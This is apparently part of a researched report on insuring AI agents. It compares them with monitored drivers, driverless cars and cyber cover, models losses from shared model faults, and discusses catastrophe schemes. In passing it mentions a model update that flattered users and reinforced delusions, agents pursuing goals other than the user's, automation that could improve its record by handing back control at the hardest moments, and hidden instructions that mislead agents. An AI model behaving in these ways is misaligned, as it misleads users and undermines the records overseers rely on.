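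## Comparing with insurance for monitored drivers, driverless cars and computer networks

The figures for the retailer's monitor are invented, because insurers have few claims from AI agents to test them against. Insurers of cars and computer networks have claims records and some experience of monitoring customers. Those records suggest that monitoring can reduce losses, but they also show that an insurer can easily credit monitoring for low losses that came from having careful customers.

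### Drivers who agree to be monitored

Drivers who accept a monitor are probably more careful than those who refuse, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate the monitor's effect. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, avoided this bias using a large US car insurer's records of more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

The insurer offered new customers a device to plug into their cars for up to six months. It recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, and it could beep when a driver did something that would worsen her score. Drivers received a discount averaging 4.6% for accepting the device, and a further discount or surcharge at renewal that depended on their score. Only 10% to 20% of customers completed the programme.

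Because the device came out after the first period, Jin and Vasserman could compare the same drivers with and without it. They used the unmonitored drivers to remove any trend that affected everyone:

effect of monitoring = change in monitored drivers' claims − change in unmonitored drivers' claims

Monitored drivers made 23% fewer liability claims with the device than after its removal. They had it for an average of 142 days, so the estimated reduction for a full six months is about 30%. Jin and Vasserman repeated the calculation for later periods, when nobody had a device, and found no difference between the groups. This makes it less likely that the groups' claims were already diverging for another reason.

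Safer drivers were also more likely to volunteer for monitoring. In the first six months, monitored drivers made an average of 0.014 fewer claims each than similar unmonitored drivers. The device accounts for 0.009 of that gap, or 64%, and the rest arose because safer drivers volunteered more often. An insurer that attributed the whole gap to the device would have overestimated its effect by more than half. An insurer could easily make the same mistake when comparing businesses that let it monitor their AI agents with businesses that refuse.

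Drivers stopped driving more safely when the monitoring ended, but their scores still predicted claims. Over the following six months, the fifth of drivers with the best scores made about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the fifth with the worst scores made about 40% more. A driver's habits change slowly, so an insurer can price several renewals from one period of monitoring. But if the retailer replaced its agent's model in the spring, a score from the previous autumn would describe a system no longer in use.

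Jin and Vasserman also built a model of how drivers choose insurers, to estimate who gained from the programme. The amounts below are averages over all drivers in the market, monitored or not, compared with a market that had no monitoring:

| | Change per driver per year |
|---|---|
| Drivers | +$11.60 |
| The insurer | +$7.90 |
| Its competitors | −$6.20 |
| Total | +$13.30 |

Safer driving produced $8.50 of the total. Much of the insurer's gain came at its competitors' expense, because it could identify safe drivers and offer them a better price. These estimates assume that neither the insurer nor its competitors would have charged different basic prices without the programme. They also include a monitoring cost of $35 per driver.

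The total is small partly because few drivers took part. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would have to gain $93 before agreeing to be monitored, because of the loss of privacy or the extra effort. A business might want far more before letting an insurer read its agent's logs, which can contain customers' messages and suppliers' prices.

In the model, a law requiring the insurer to share its scores would have left drivers worse off. Competitors could use the scores without paying for them, so the insurer would offer smaller discounts and fewer drivers would accept a monitoring device. Trout and colleagues propose that AI insurers pool their data on incidents. Pooling scores for individual businesses could considerably weaken an insurer's reasons for monitoring, but pooling incident reports should do less damage because the reports need not reveal which customers are good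 risks.

The 30% reduction applies to people who chose to be monitored. Those who refused may have been less able to change how they drove, so compulsory monitoring might have a smaller effect. Jin and Vasserman also could not separate the effect of the prospect of a discount from the effect of knowing the device was there.

### When monitoring changes less

Jin (2023) found from sensor data that drivers who used a hand-held phone were more likely to crash. Drivers did not change this habit when their insurance cover changed, or when bad weather made it more dangerous. But a single text-message warning reduced it by 15%, and the reduction lasted. Jin concludes that many drivers were not thinking about the risk at all, so changing who would pay for a crash had no effect on them.

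The study suggests that some of the benefit of monitoring may come from telling people what they are doing, though it did not test a monitoring programme, and phone use is only one cause of crashes. The retailer's clerk probably doesn't know the company's premium and wouldn't receive the discount. Showing her the double charges she approved last month would cost almost nothing and might do more than the discount does.

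Feedback is hard to evaluate when people choose how much of it to read. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (2023) used data from a company that sells a monitored car policy with an app. Drivers who engaged more with the app tended to improve more, but the analysis had to separate drivers of different ability and allow for differences in timing. Drivers who are trying to improve may also open the app more often, so the correlation is weak evidence that the app helped. The study also measured driving style, which is only an indirect indicator of claims.

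An inaccurate monitor may not be worth using. Holmstrom's reasoning implies that insurers should use even a noisy one, but Holzapfel, Peter and Richter (2024) point out in *Mitigating moral hazard with usage‐based insurance* that monitored policies still have market shares in the single digits. In their model, insurers use a monitor only if it is accurate enough. A less accurate monitor can support only a small difference in premium, too small to make policyholders better off.

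The retailer's illustrative figures show why accuracy matters, in a much simpler setting than theirs. Suppose the retailer has full cover, and the insurer charges $120,000 when a monitor reports that the clerk is doing the extra checks and $360,000 when it reports that she isn't. If the monitor is right with probability q, the checks save the retailer this much premium on average:

premium saved = (2q − 1) × $240,000

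The checks cost $100,000, so the retailer does them only if q is above about 71%. A monitor that is right 70% of the time, though much better than chance, wouldn't change what the retailer does at these prices. The insurer could widen the gap between the two premiums, but a careful retailer would then pay a larger surcharge whenever the monitor was wrong, and might prefer a policy without monitoring.

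In the model in *Technology improvements in monitoring* (Holzapfel, Peter and Richter, 2022), imperfect monitoring leads policyholders to take precautions at random, and no contract makes them always take precautions. More accurate monitoring helps policyholders only if it makes them take precautions more often. An insurer therefore can't assume that a business with a monitor will check every payment.

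Wrong readings also take up the insurer's time. In a University of Iowa article about the 2024 paper, Snee gives the example of a driver who swerves to avoid a crash, where a sensor may record only the swerve. One German insurer dropped a trial of monitored car policies because its staff could not keep up with calls from drivers explaining why they didn't deserve a penalty. A refund agent could cause similar disputes. An unusually large refund looks suspicious in a log, but the retailer may have had to recall a faulty product that week.

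### Why better driverless cars can lower premiums

Driverless cars best support the idea that a more capable AI system should cost less to insure. In 2024, the reinsurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo compared liability claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers, and found far fewer per mile for Waymo. Waymo had an interest in the result, but insurance claims are stronger evidence than a company's own count of its mistakes.

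The retailer lost the benefit of its better model by giving the agent more work, lighter review and higher limits. There are fewer ways to lose the benefit of better software in a car. If the car drives more miles, the insurer can charge for them. A fully driverless car has no human driver whose attention can lapse, and better software doesn't make the car heavier or raise the speed limit.

The insurer also finds out about most crashes quickly. The other driver can see the damage, and the car's sensors have usually recorded what happened. Disputes over fault and the costs of an injury may continue for years, but the insurer knows there was a crash. If the retailer's agent charges the wrong card, the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody reads a bank statement.

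Another advantage is that the car's work has limits. Weil and colleagues explain that a car with "high automation", the level below full automation, drives itself only within a limited service area. An insurer can price the risk of driving there and reconsider the price when the operator adds a new city or starts driving in snow. But an AI agent with access to email and a payment system can move into new kinds of work without anyone deciding to expand its role.

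Weil and colleagues expect failures caused by a lack of ability to become rarer and less severe as AI systems improve, though they say these failures could increase if people give the systems harder tasks faster than the systems improve. Such failures are the most likely cause of harm from driverless cars. AI agents may also cause harm by pursuing something other than what the user wanted, and Weil and colleagues think that risk could rise with capability. Experience with driverless cars is therefore more useful for judging whether an agent will misread an invoice than whether it will ignore an instruction.

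A lower premium for a car owner doesn't always mean less harm. As cars take over the driving, Weil and colleagues expect liability to shift from careless drivers to the companies that make the cars and their software. A large manufacturer may pay its own claims instead of buying insurance. The owner's premium would then fall even if crashes were just as frequent.

### Which human drivers to compare with

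A robotaxi's claims per mile mean little unless they are compared with those of human drivers in the same city, on the same kinds of road and at the same times of day. The human drivers should also have similarly modern cars, since automatic braking makes some of them safer too. Reporting may also differ, because two neighbours might settle a scratched bumper in cash, but few people would do that with a robotaxi company.

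The problem is greater for cars that people can also drive themselves, because they choose when to switch the automation on. To use invented figures, suppose drivers cause two claims per million miles on motorways and eight in cities, and drive equally far on each, so they average five. If they use automation only on motorways, and it is exactly as safe there as they are, it will produce 60% fewer claims per mile than their average.

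An insurer that priced automated miles separately could reasonably offer a 60% discount in this case, because that would be the right price for motorway miles. Suppose a software update then let the cars drive themselves in cities, and half of the automated miles moved there. Claims would rise from two to five per million automated miles, making the discount far too large, even though the system drove no worse on either kind of road. The retailer's insurer would make the same mistake if it based its rate on routine refunds and the agent then started handling disputes.

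The insurer also needs a rule for crashes that happen just after the automation hands control back to the driver. If these crashes are counted against the human, the system could improve its record by handing back control at the most difficult moments. The same question arises when an AI agent passes a nearly ruined transaction to a clerk.

### How many miles it takes to measure rare crashes

An insurer can get a usable claims rate from minor crashes fairly soon, but that rate may be little help in predicting the worst crashes. Weil and colleagues put US road deaths at about 40,000 a year. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so about one death occurs every 80 million miles.

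By the rule used earlier for tests with no errors, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than average. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only about a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, so its operator would probably need a much longer record to prove that its cars had a lower death rate.

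Small claims can be actively misleading in the meantime. Suppose human drivers have these claims in every 10 million miles, and a driverless fleet has a fifth as many minor claims but three times as many severe ones (all the figures are invented):

| | Minor claims, $5,000 each | Severe claims, $2 million each | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 40 | 0.1 | $400,000 |
| Driverless fleet | 8 | 0.3 | $640,000 |

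The fleet costs 60% more to insure, but it has about a 74% chance of having no severe claim in its first 10 million miles. If it has none, the insurer would see only about $40,000 in claims and might conclude that the fleet was 90% cheaper than human drivers.

Nothing suggests that real fleets follow this pattern, and software that avoids small collisions probably avoids many large ones too. The link between small and large errors is weaker for a refund agent. Handling thousands of $15 refunds correctly does little to prepare it to spot a forged change to a supplier's bank details.

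### Whether cyber insurers prevent losses

Cyber insurance covers businesses against attacks on their computer networks and, in many policies, technical failures. Insurers first relied on yearly questionnaires, which applicants often answered incorrectly. Many now scan a customer's systems from the outside throughout the year, warn the customer about weaknesses, and require basic controls such as a second login check. Some offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

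Trout and colleagues argue that this works, and their main evidence is insurers' loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums). In US regulators' data on the 20 largest groups of cyber insurers, the quarter of groups with the lowest loss ratios consistently did more than 20% better than the market. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment) surged. They take this as a sign that the best insurers chose customers more carefully and did more to control losses.

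Ranking insurers by their results always produces a gap, even if they are equally good. Suppose 20 identical insurers have loss ratios that vary only by luck, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The best five would beat the worst five by about 60 points in an average year. A ransomware surge would widen the gap, because a few large attacks would then make more difference to each insurer's total. If the same insurers led the ranking every year, that would be much better evidence that some insurers are better than others. Trout and colleagues name two specialists, Corvus and Beazley, that offer extensive help with security and report low loss ratios. Corvus announced a ratio of 36% in 2023.

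A loss ratio can also improve without any change in losses. An insurer that pays $60 in claims for every $100 of premium has a loss ratio of 60%. If it raises the premium to $150 and pays the same claims, the ratio falls to 40%. Trout and colleagues accept that higher premiums narrowed the gap after the surge. The ratio also leaves out losses the policy doesn't cover. Trout and colleagues report that businesses with cyber insurance are covered for only 28% of the losses from an average breach.

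Choosing customers well can lower the ratio in the same way. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by Gallagher Re that better risk selection could cut cyber insurers' loss ratios by 16%. An insurer that scans applicants and turns away the weakest will have fewer claims, but the firms it rejects are just as exposed as before, and the scans reduce harm only if someone fixes the problems they find.

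### Insured and uninsured firms in Germany

In Germany, losses among firms with cyber insurance rose by about 70% over four years, while the cost of cybercrime to the whole economy rose by 250%, according to Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025). Trout and colleagues, who cite Allianz Commercial, say the comparison comes from a survey of businesses, but Allianz Commercial attributes it to insurance industry figures.

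Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) calls the difference a "resilience gap" of more than 3:1, which is the ratio of the two increases. Losses grew to 1.7 times their starting level among insured firms and to 3.5 times across the economy. Insured firms' losses therefore ended up at about half of what they would have been at the general rate.

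The two figures may not measure the same things. An economy-wide estimate can include costs that a cyber policy excludes. If the insured figure reflects what insurers paid, higher retentions or tighter terms would have slowed its growth. If it is a total and more firms bought insurance during those years, the improvement per firm would be larger than it looks.

Insured firms would not be a random sample even if the measurements were perfect. Tresa Stephens, who heads cyber insurance in North America for Allianz Commercial, says that firms that buy cover "tend to be risk aware" and more willing to invest in security. The company also credits its advice and the controls it requires, but the German figures can't separate these explanations. It also cites a statistic that only 7% of highly resilient organisations lack cyber insurance, which could be because resilient firms buy insurance or because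 insurance makes them resilient.

Cyber insurers also face a difficulty that car insurers don't, because attackers look for easy targets and a firm that improves its security may send them elsewhere. Michael Daum, who runs cyber claims at Allianz Commercial, says attackers are "moving down the chain" to less protected companies. The telecoms company Verizon found that ransomware was involved in 88% of data breaches at small and medium-sized firms, compared with 39% at large ones.

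Suppose 100 attacks a year fall equally on insured and uninsured firms. Insured firms add new controls, and 20 of their 50 attacks move to uninsured firms, leaving 30 attacks on the insured group and 70 on the uninsured group. Comparing the two groups makes the controls appear to have cut attacks by 57%. The insurer does save money, but the economy as a whole doesn't, because there are still 100 attacks. Similarly, a retailer that makes its refund agent harder to trick may send fraudsters to another shop, though fixing the agent's ordinary errors doesn't shift losses to other shops.

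Many scholars doubt that cyber insurers have improved security much, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is that criminals may demand more money, or attack more often, if they expect an insurer to pay.

### Where early detection seems to help

There is stronger evidence that a fast response limits the damage from an attack. In the first half of 2025, Allianz Commercial received about 300 cyber claims, about the same number as a year earlier, but their average size fell by more than half. Claims over €1 million became about 30% less frequent. The company thinks its customers were stopping attacks earlier. A few large attacks can change the average over a period as short as six months, but earlier detection would produce this pattern.

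In an example from Allianz Commercial, a cyberattack on a hypothetical manufacturer with 2,000 employees costs about €20,000 if the firm contains it before the intruder gains administrator access. If the intruder encrypts the whole network, the cost is about €20 million, including two weeks of lost business. The example compares two outcomes for a single firm, so the thousandfold difference is not the average saving from early containment.

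Two cyberattacks on British retailers in 2025 also had different results. Marks & Spencer expected to lose about £300 million in profit after months of disruption to its online sales and stock systems. The Co-operative reportedly stopped its attackers before they could encrypt its systems. The attackers still compromised the data of about six million customers, so early detection limited some kinds of harm much more than others.

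Cyber insurers could learn more about prevention by copying the method used for drivers. An insurer that wants all its customers to add a second login check could randomly pick half to start this year and the rest next year. If claims fell only in the first group, the check would be the likely reason, because both groups had already chosen to buy insurance. Insurers of AI agents could introduce monitoring the same way from the beginning, while there are still customers without it to compare with.

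### How AI agents compare

The retailer's agent faces a mixture of these risks. Its ordinary mistakes involve no adversary, so driverless cars are the closer comparison. The retailer can make that comparison closer by limiting the agent to orders in its own records. When someone sends the agent a forged invoice or a message with hidden instructions, the risk is more like an attack on a network. Evidence of such an attack may also disappear because, as Trout and colleagues note, a web page that misled an agent may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

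Agents differ most from cars in what a record can prove. Hard braking is a sign of dangerous driving, and a crash leaves damage. But as Trout and colleagues point out, a failing agent often seems to be working normally while it produces plausible wrong answers. The retailer's log may show a refund in full detail without showing whether the customer sent anything back. An insurer therefore can't expect a 30% reduction in losses from logging alone.

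The comparison also affects how often an insurer should check risk. The car insurer learned a lot about a driver's later claims from one six-month period of monitoring. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues recommend repeating technical tests frequently, for example every quarter, which is closer to current practice in cyber insurance.

| | Monitored drivers | Driverless cars | Computer networks | AI agents |
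|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is recorded | Speed, braking, mileage and time of day, often for only a few months | Sensor data from the car and its surroundings | Weaknesses visible from outside, and internal activity if the firm logs it | Actions and payments if the business logs them, but often not whether they were correct |
| How fast harm appears | Usually at once, though injury costs can take years | Usually at once, though injury costs can take years | At once when systems stop working, but often later when data is stolen | At once for a deleted database, but after weeks or never for a wrong charge |
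| Whether an adversary adapts | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, and attackers may move to weaker firms | Yes for fraud and hidden instructions, no for ordinary mistakes |
| Whether the risk changes between renewals | Slowly, as habits and circumstances change | Yes, with software updates and new service areas | Yes, with new flaws and methods of attack | Yes, with new models, more work, lighter review and higher limits |

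## Adding a charge for failures that hit many customers at once

The retailer's losses so far have come from its own agent's mistakes. An insurer with thousands of similar customers can predict the total of such losses fairly well, because a bad year for one customer is usually an ordinary year for the others. The insurer can't rely on this if a faulty update to a widely used model reaches all of them on the same morning. The premium therefore needs an extra charge for accumulation risk, which is insurers' term for the risk that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once.

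### Why selling more policies stops helping

With its monitor, the retailer has six uncaught errors a year at an average of $20,000 each, for an expected loss of $120,000. If the errors are independent and all cost the same, the standard deviation of the yearly loss, or how far it typically strays from the average, is about $49,000. For an insurer with 100 such customers, the average loss per customer typically strays only a tenth as far.

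Xu and colleagues add a shared failure to this picture. In a normal year, each customer's losses depend on its own agent. With probability q, a fault in the common model changes every customer's losses together. As the number of policies grows, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the average loss falls towards this value and no further:

remaining variance = q × (1 − q) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss in a normal year)²

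With enough policies, the customers' individual luck cancels out. The average loss then has one value in a normal year and another in a year with a shared failure, and the formula is the variance of that average. Adding another customer doesn't reduce this variance, because the new customer will have the same kind of year as the rest.

Suppose each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that costs every customer $6 million, perhaps because each agent wrongly charges 60,000 people $100. The expected loss per customer rises to 0.99 × $120,000 + 0.01 × $6,000,000, or $178,800. However many customers are insured, the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below √(0.01 × 0.99) × $5,880,000, or about $585,000.

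| Customers insured | Standard deviation of the average loss, no shared fault | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $49,000 | $587,000 |
| 100 | $4,900 | $585,000 |
| 10,000 | $490 | $585,000 |

An insurer with 1,000 of these customers would pay about $120 million in a normal year and $6 billion in a shared failure. If it charged each customer only the expected loss, it would need more than 33 years of premiums to collect $6 billion. Doubling the number of customers would double both payouts.

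### What the shared fault adds to the premium

The premium formula that Xu and colleagues use adds a fraction of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For a large group of customers with no shared fault, even the worst years cost close to $120,000 each, so a tail weight of 0.3 adds $36,000. With the shared fault, the worst 5% of years consists of the 1% with a failure and another 4% that are nearly normal:

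(1% × $6,000,000 + 4% × $120,000) ÷ 5% = $1,296,000

The same weight now adds about $389,000. Expected loss has risen by half, but the risk load is almost eleven times as large.

Even that may be too little, because averaging the failure with four ordinary years hides how much money the insurer would need if the failure happened. In Sahasrabuddhe's example at the start, each dollar of capital costs policyholders about 12 cents a year after investment income. To pay every claim in a shared failure, the insurer needs $6 million per customer in premium and capital combined. That is about $5.2 million of capital and about $810,000 of premium before expenses. Of that premium, $630,000 is risk load.

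Few retailers would pay $810,000 to cover an expected loss of $178,800. The insurer could cap its payout to each policyholder at $1 million a year, which would lower the $585,000 floor to about $88,000. The retailer would then bear the other $5 million, or its own customers would if it went bankrupt. The insurer could also pass the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, but the reinsurer may be covering many insurers against the same fault.

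### Why monitoring individual agents does little about it

Without the monitor, the retailer's loss in a normal year is $360,000 and the floor is about $561,000. The monitor cuts total expected loss from $416,400 to $178,800. It also raises the floor slightly, to $585,000, because it reduces losses in normal years while the shared failure costs as much as before.

The shared fault also adds $60,000 a year to expected loss. That alone exceeds the $50,000 that the retailer's customers and suppliers faced under the weaker model, although the $50,000 leaves out losses from any shared fault the weaker model might have had.

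A monitor could catch part of a shared failure. If it cut the damage per customer in half, to $3 million, the floor would fall to about $287,000. But a monitor built on the same model may have the same fault, and a clerk used to a few alarms a day could suddenly get thousands.

Limiting how many customers a fault can reach would do much more. Suppose the supplier releases each update to a tenth of its customers first and withdraws any faulty update before it reaches the rest. In a failure, the average loss across all the insurer's customers would be $708,000 instead of $6 million, and the floor would fall to about $58,500. The retailer would have to rely on its supplier to arrange this.

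An insurer could also spread its customers across suppliers. If it split them into three equal groups whose suppliers fail independently, the floor would be about $338,000. The chance of at least one failure in a year would be nearly 3%, but each failure would affect only a third of the customers.

Trout and colleagues propose protections for whole networks of agents, including circuit breakers that slow activity everywhere and firewalls that stop malicious instructions from spreading between companies. They find that today's defences mostly help a single organisation cope with heavy traffic or an outage.

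### How many agents depend on the same suppliers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind over 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry’s Glass Jaw?* suggests that actuaries reconsider how often they expect large cyber losses, because failures at providers such as Amazon and Microsoft have already contributed to near misses.

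These shares are only a rough guide to how many agents would fail together. Each supplier offers several models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup from another supplier. Trout and colleagues also say that nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents rely on the same three companies.

A backup works best in an outage, when everyone can see that the main model has stopped. It is less useful if the model keeps running but starts making wrong payments. In 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. A payments agent can do a lot of damage in a week.

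Agents can also fail together even when their models come from different suppliers. Researchers found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. A court ruling could also make thousands of businesses liable for conduct they had thought was safe. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

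Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and concluded that dependence on a few models was the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover. The other threats mostly resemble problems insurers already know. The researchers cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said insurers might absorb one very large loss but could not readily price a supplier's mistake that created "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

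No shared fault in AI agents has yet caused a catastrophic loss, so the 1% chance in the retailer's example can't be estimated from past claims. If the true chance were 0.1%, the floor would be about $186,000. A tenfold error in the probability therefore changes the floor only about threefold, but it changes the expected loss from the shared fault tenfold.

### When single losses are too large to pool

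Pooling can also fail without a common cause if the largest losses are extreme enough. A common model of such "heavy-tailed" losses is:

chance of a loss larger than x = constant ÷ xᵃ

The smaller a is, the more often enormous losses occur. To halve the uncertainty in its average loss, an insurer needs four times as many policies if losses are ordinary, and about eight times as many if a is 1.5. If a is 1 or less, the average never stabilizes, however many policies the insurer sells.

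Trout and colleagues see signs that AI losses are moving in this direction, but the large cases described earlier are too few and too uncertain to estimate *a*. Those cases are enough reason to test a premium against much larger losses than any so far, but not to assume that pooling has already failed.

### Where private cover runs out

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. Their smaller category includes events like the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update disabled computers around the world and cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. They put the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, and the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost about $20 trillion, in the larger category.

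They argue that such losses are too large and too closely linked for insurers to hold enough capital at a price customers would pay. A catastrophe might also shrink that capital just as claims arrived. Leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the return on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT's launch, so a collapse of confidence in AI would reduce the value of insurers' investments.

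The $50 billion figure is a judgement based on past disasters rather than a calculation. The size of the loss alone can't explain it, because private insurers paid over $40 billion for Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which is more than $50 billion in today's money. But those insurers had decades of storm records, and a hurricane in Louisiana doesn't damage houses in Japan. EconoFact reports that with AI, insurers lack reliable data on incidents and also fear very high costs.

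For now, insurers control accumulation risk by excluding large failures of a supplier's model and by keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they share data and model AI catastrophes.

### What cover the leading developers have

A failure in one model could lead thousands of businesses to claim against its developer. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity after a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also doubted whether insurers had the expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*) and said its current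 policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

Companies list almost everything that could go wrong in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so these warnings don't measure how much insurers can cover. An actual loss is better evidence. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported in October 2025 that part of the money would come from the company's own funds. Copyright claims over training data differ from an agent's errors, but the settlement is only 3% of $50 billion.

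Sellers also notes that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse others without a maximum. If a developer gave 1,000 businesses like the retailer an uncapped indemnity that covered their losses from a shared fault, it would owe the whole $6 billion. This would better protect the businesses' insurers, but only if the developer could pay.

Anthropic could pay that much. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Much of the cash may not be available for a far larger claim, because Anthropic has those commitments to meet and customers might leave after a catastrophe.

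OpenAI has said it has insurance and is considering other structures as it grows. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* cites one unnamed person who said OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. OpenAI said it did not have one at the time. A captive can set money aside for claims, but one large loss can empty it and leave the parent company to pay the rest.

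### What outside audits might tell an insurer

Trout and colleagues expect audits and technical tests to be as necessary for insuring developers against catastrophes as for insuring the businesses that use their models. Because there are so few developers to cover, an insurer could examine each one closely.

An insurer would learn most from an audit of how each developer releases and withdraws its models. In the retailer's example, a staged release cut the floor from $585,000 to $58,500, so evidence that a developer always stages its releases would be far more useful than a general statement that it manages risk well. The insurer would also want to know how many customers use each model and how quickly the developer has withdrawn faulty updates in the past.

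Audits may not provide this. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its procedures even if the procedures are inadequate. The insurer also needs to see the findings, which developers may prefer to keep private. If all the auditors use the same checklist, they may all miss the same weakness.

### How nuclear insurance divides a catastrophe

US electricity companies would not build nuclear power stations until insurance limited what an accident could cost them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led to a system with three layers. An accident that caused $20 billion of damage would divide roughly as follows:

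| Layer | Who pays | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The first $500 million | Ordinary insurers | $0.5 billion |
| The next $13 billion | All nuclear operators together | $13 billion |
| Anything more | The government | $6.5 billion |

The government's layer is less certain than the table suggests, because the Act commits Congress only to consider further compensation, not to pay a fixed sum. Trout and colleagues still credit the arrangement with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market, and say it has earned the government a modest surplus.

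The operators' layer gives each company a reason to care about the others' safety. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry set up an organization to inspect operators and an insurer owned by the operators, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Operators with better safety records paid less. Serious incidents fell sharply, and nuclear insurers kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after the accident, so these improvements can't be attributed to insurance alone.

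Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers were pricing accidents accurately by the 1970s despite having very little data, which is encouraging for AI. But those insurers could send engineers to inspect a reactor that would change little for years, while an AI model may be obsolete before an inspector finishes reporting on it.

There are also far fewer AI developers than reactors. If six developers shared a $13 billion layer equally, each would owe about $2.2 billion, compared with around $140 million for each of the more than 90 US reactors. The larger developers could afford that. The greater difficulty is that a method of attack that works on one developer's models may work on every developer's models, whereas an accident at one reactor seldom damages another.

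### Proposals for a mutual, compulsory cover and catastrophe bonds

Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading developers form a mutual, an insurer they would own, to cover catastrophes, with ordinary insurers supplying expertise and some of the money. A post from the Institute for Law & AI explains the advantage with fire insurance. Making a house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, so the owner gets only part of the benefit. An insurer that covers most of the street gets much more of it, and so has a stronger reason to pay for the improvement. Similarly, a mutual would have a stronger reason than any single developer to pay for safety research that its members can share.

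The insurer's formula gives grounds for an objection to mutuals: one with only a handful of members barely pools risk, and a flaw common to all their models would hit every member at once. Developers competing for customers may also be reluctant to show one another their worst failures, although a mutual could reduce that problem by having its own independent inspectors.

Trout recommends a law to bring such an insurer about. It would make cover compulsory only for catastrophic harm, require high coverage limits, and bar developers from meeting the requirement with a captive insurer that covers nobody else. Without that bar, a developer could comply by moving its own money into a subsidiary, and no outsider would have a reason to check its precautions.

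Trout considers the objections that insurers can't price the risk, that they might lobby for weaker rules, and that compulsory insurance might replace direct regulation. The nuclear record partly answers the first. Choosing how much cover to require is also difficult. If a law required $100 billion of cover and insurers offered only $20 billion, no developer could comply, and the mandate would become a ban. A law that required only what insurers already sell wouldn't cover the disasters that justified it.

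Catastrophe bonds could raise money from outside the insurance industry. Investors pay the full sum upfront and receive interest, but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. This guarantees that the money is available, which makes the cover expensive. Suppose investors put up $1 billion against a 1% yearly risk and want 6% more than a safe investment pays. The developer would spend $60 million a year to cover an expected loss of $10 million.

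Such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Some proponents hope the bonds' price would show how dangerous investors think AI is, but Trout and colleagues reply that investors know much less than the developers. A bond also needs an event that both sides can verify. Wind speed can settle a hurricane bond within days, while a dispute over whether an AI model caused a power failure might last for years.

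### Terrorism cover after 2001 and the case for a government backstop

Before the attacks of September 2001, many US property policies covered terrorism without charging for it, much as silent cover now includes AI losses. The attacks cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including about $42 billion for destroyed property and $14 billion for loss of life. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the rest to fear that changed how people spent and travelled.

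After the 2001 terrorist attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Major building projects stopped because builders could not meet the terms of bank loans that required the cover, and airlines had to ground aircraft. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster could cause insurers to withdraw cover in a similar way and increase the economic damage. They don't separate the effect of lost insurance from that of fear in 2001, so the episode shows that a sudden withdrawal can stop business activity, but not how much it adds to the total damage.

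Insurers have already begun to withdraw cover for AI damage. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from business policies. Withdrawing cover gradually before a disaster is less disruptive than withdrawing it suddenly afterwards, because businesses have time to adjust, but they still lose the cover.

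The US government brought insurers back to terrorism cover by agreeing to pay part of the largest losses. Trout and colleagues call that programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. For AI, they favour something closer to the nuclear system, in which layers of private insurance pay first and a government promise applies to losses above them. In return, the government could demand security measures and charge developers a premium. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

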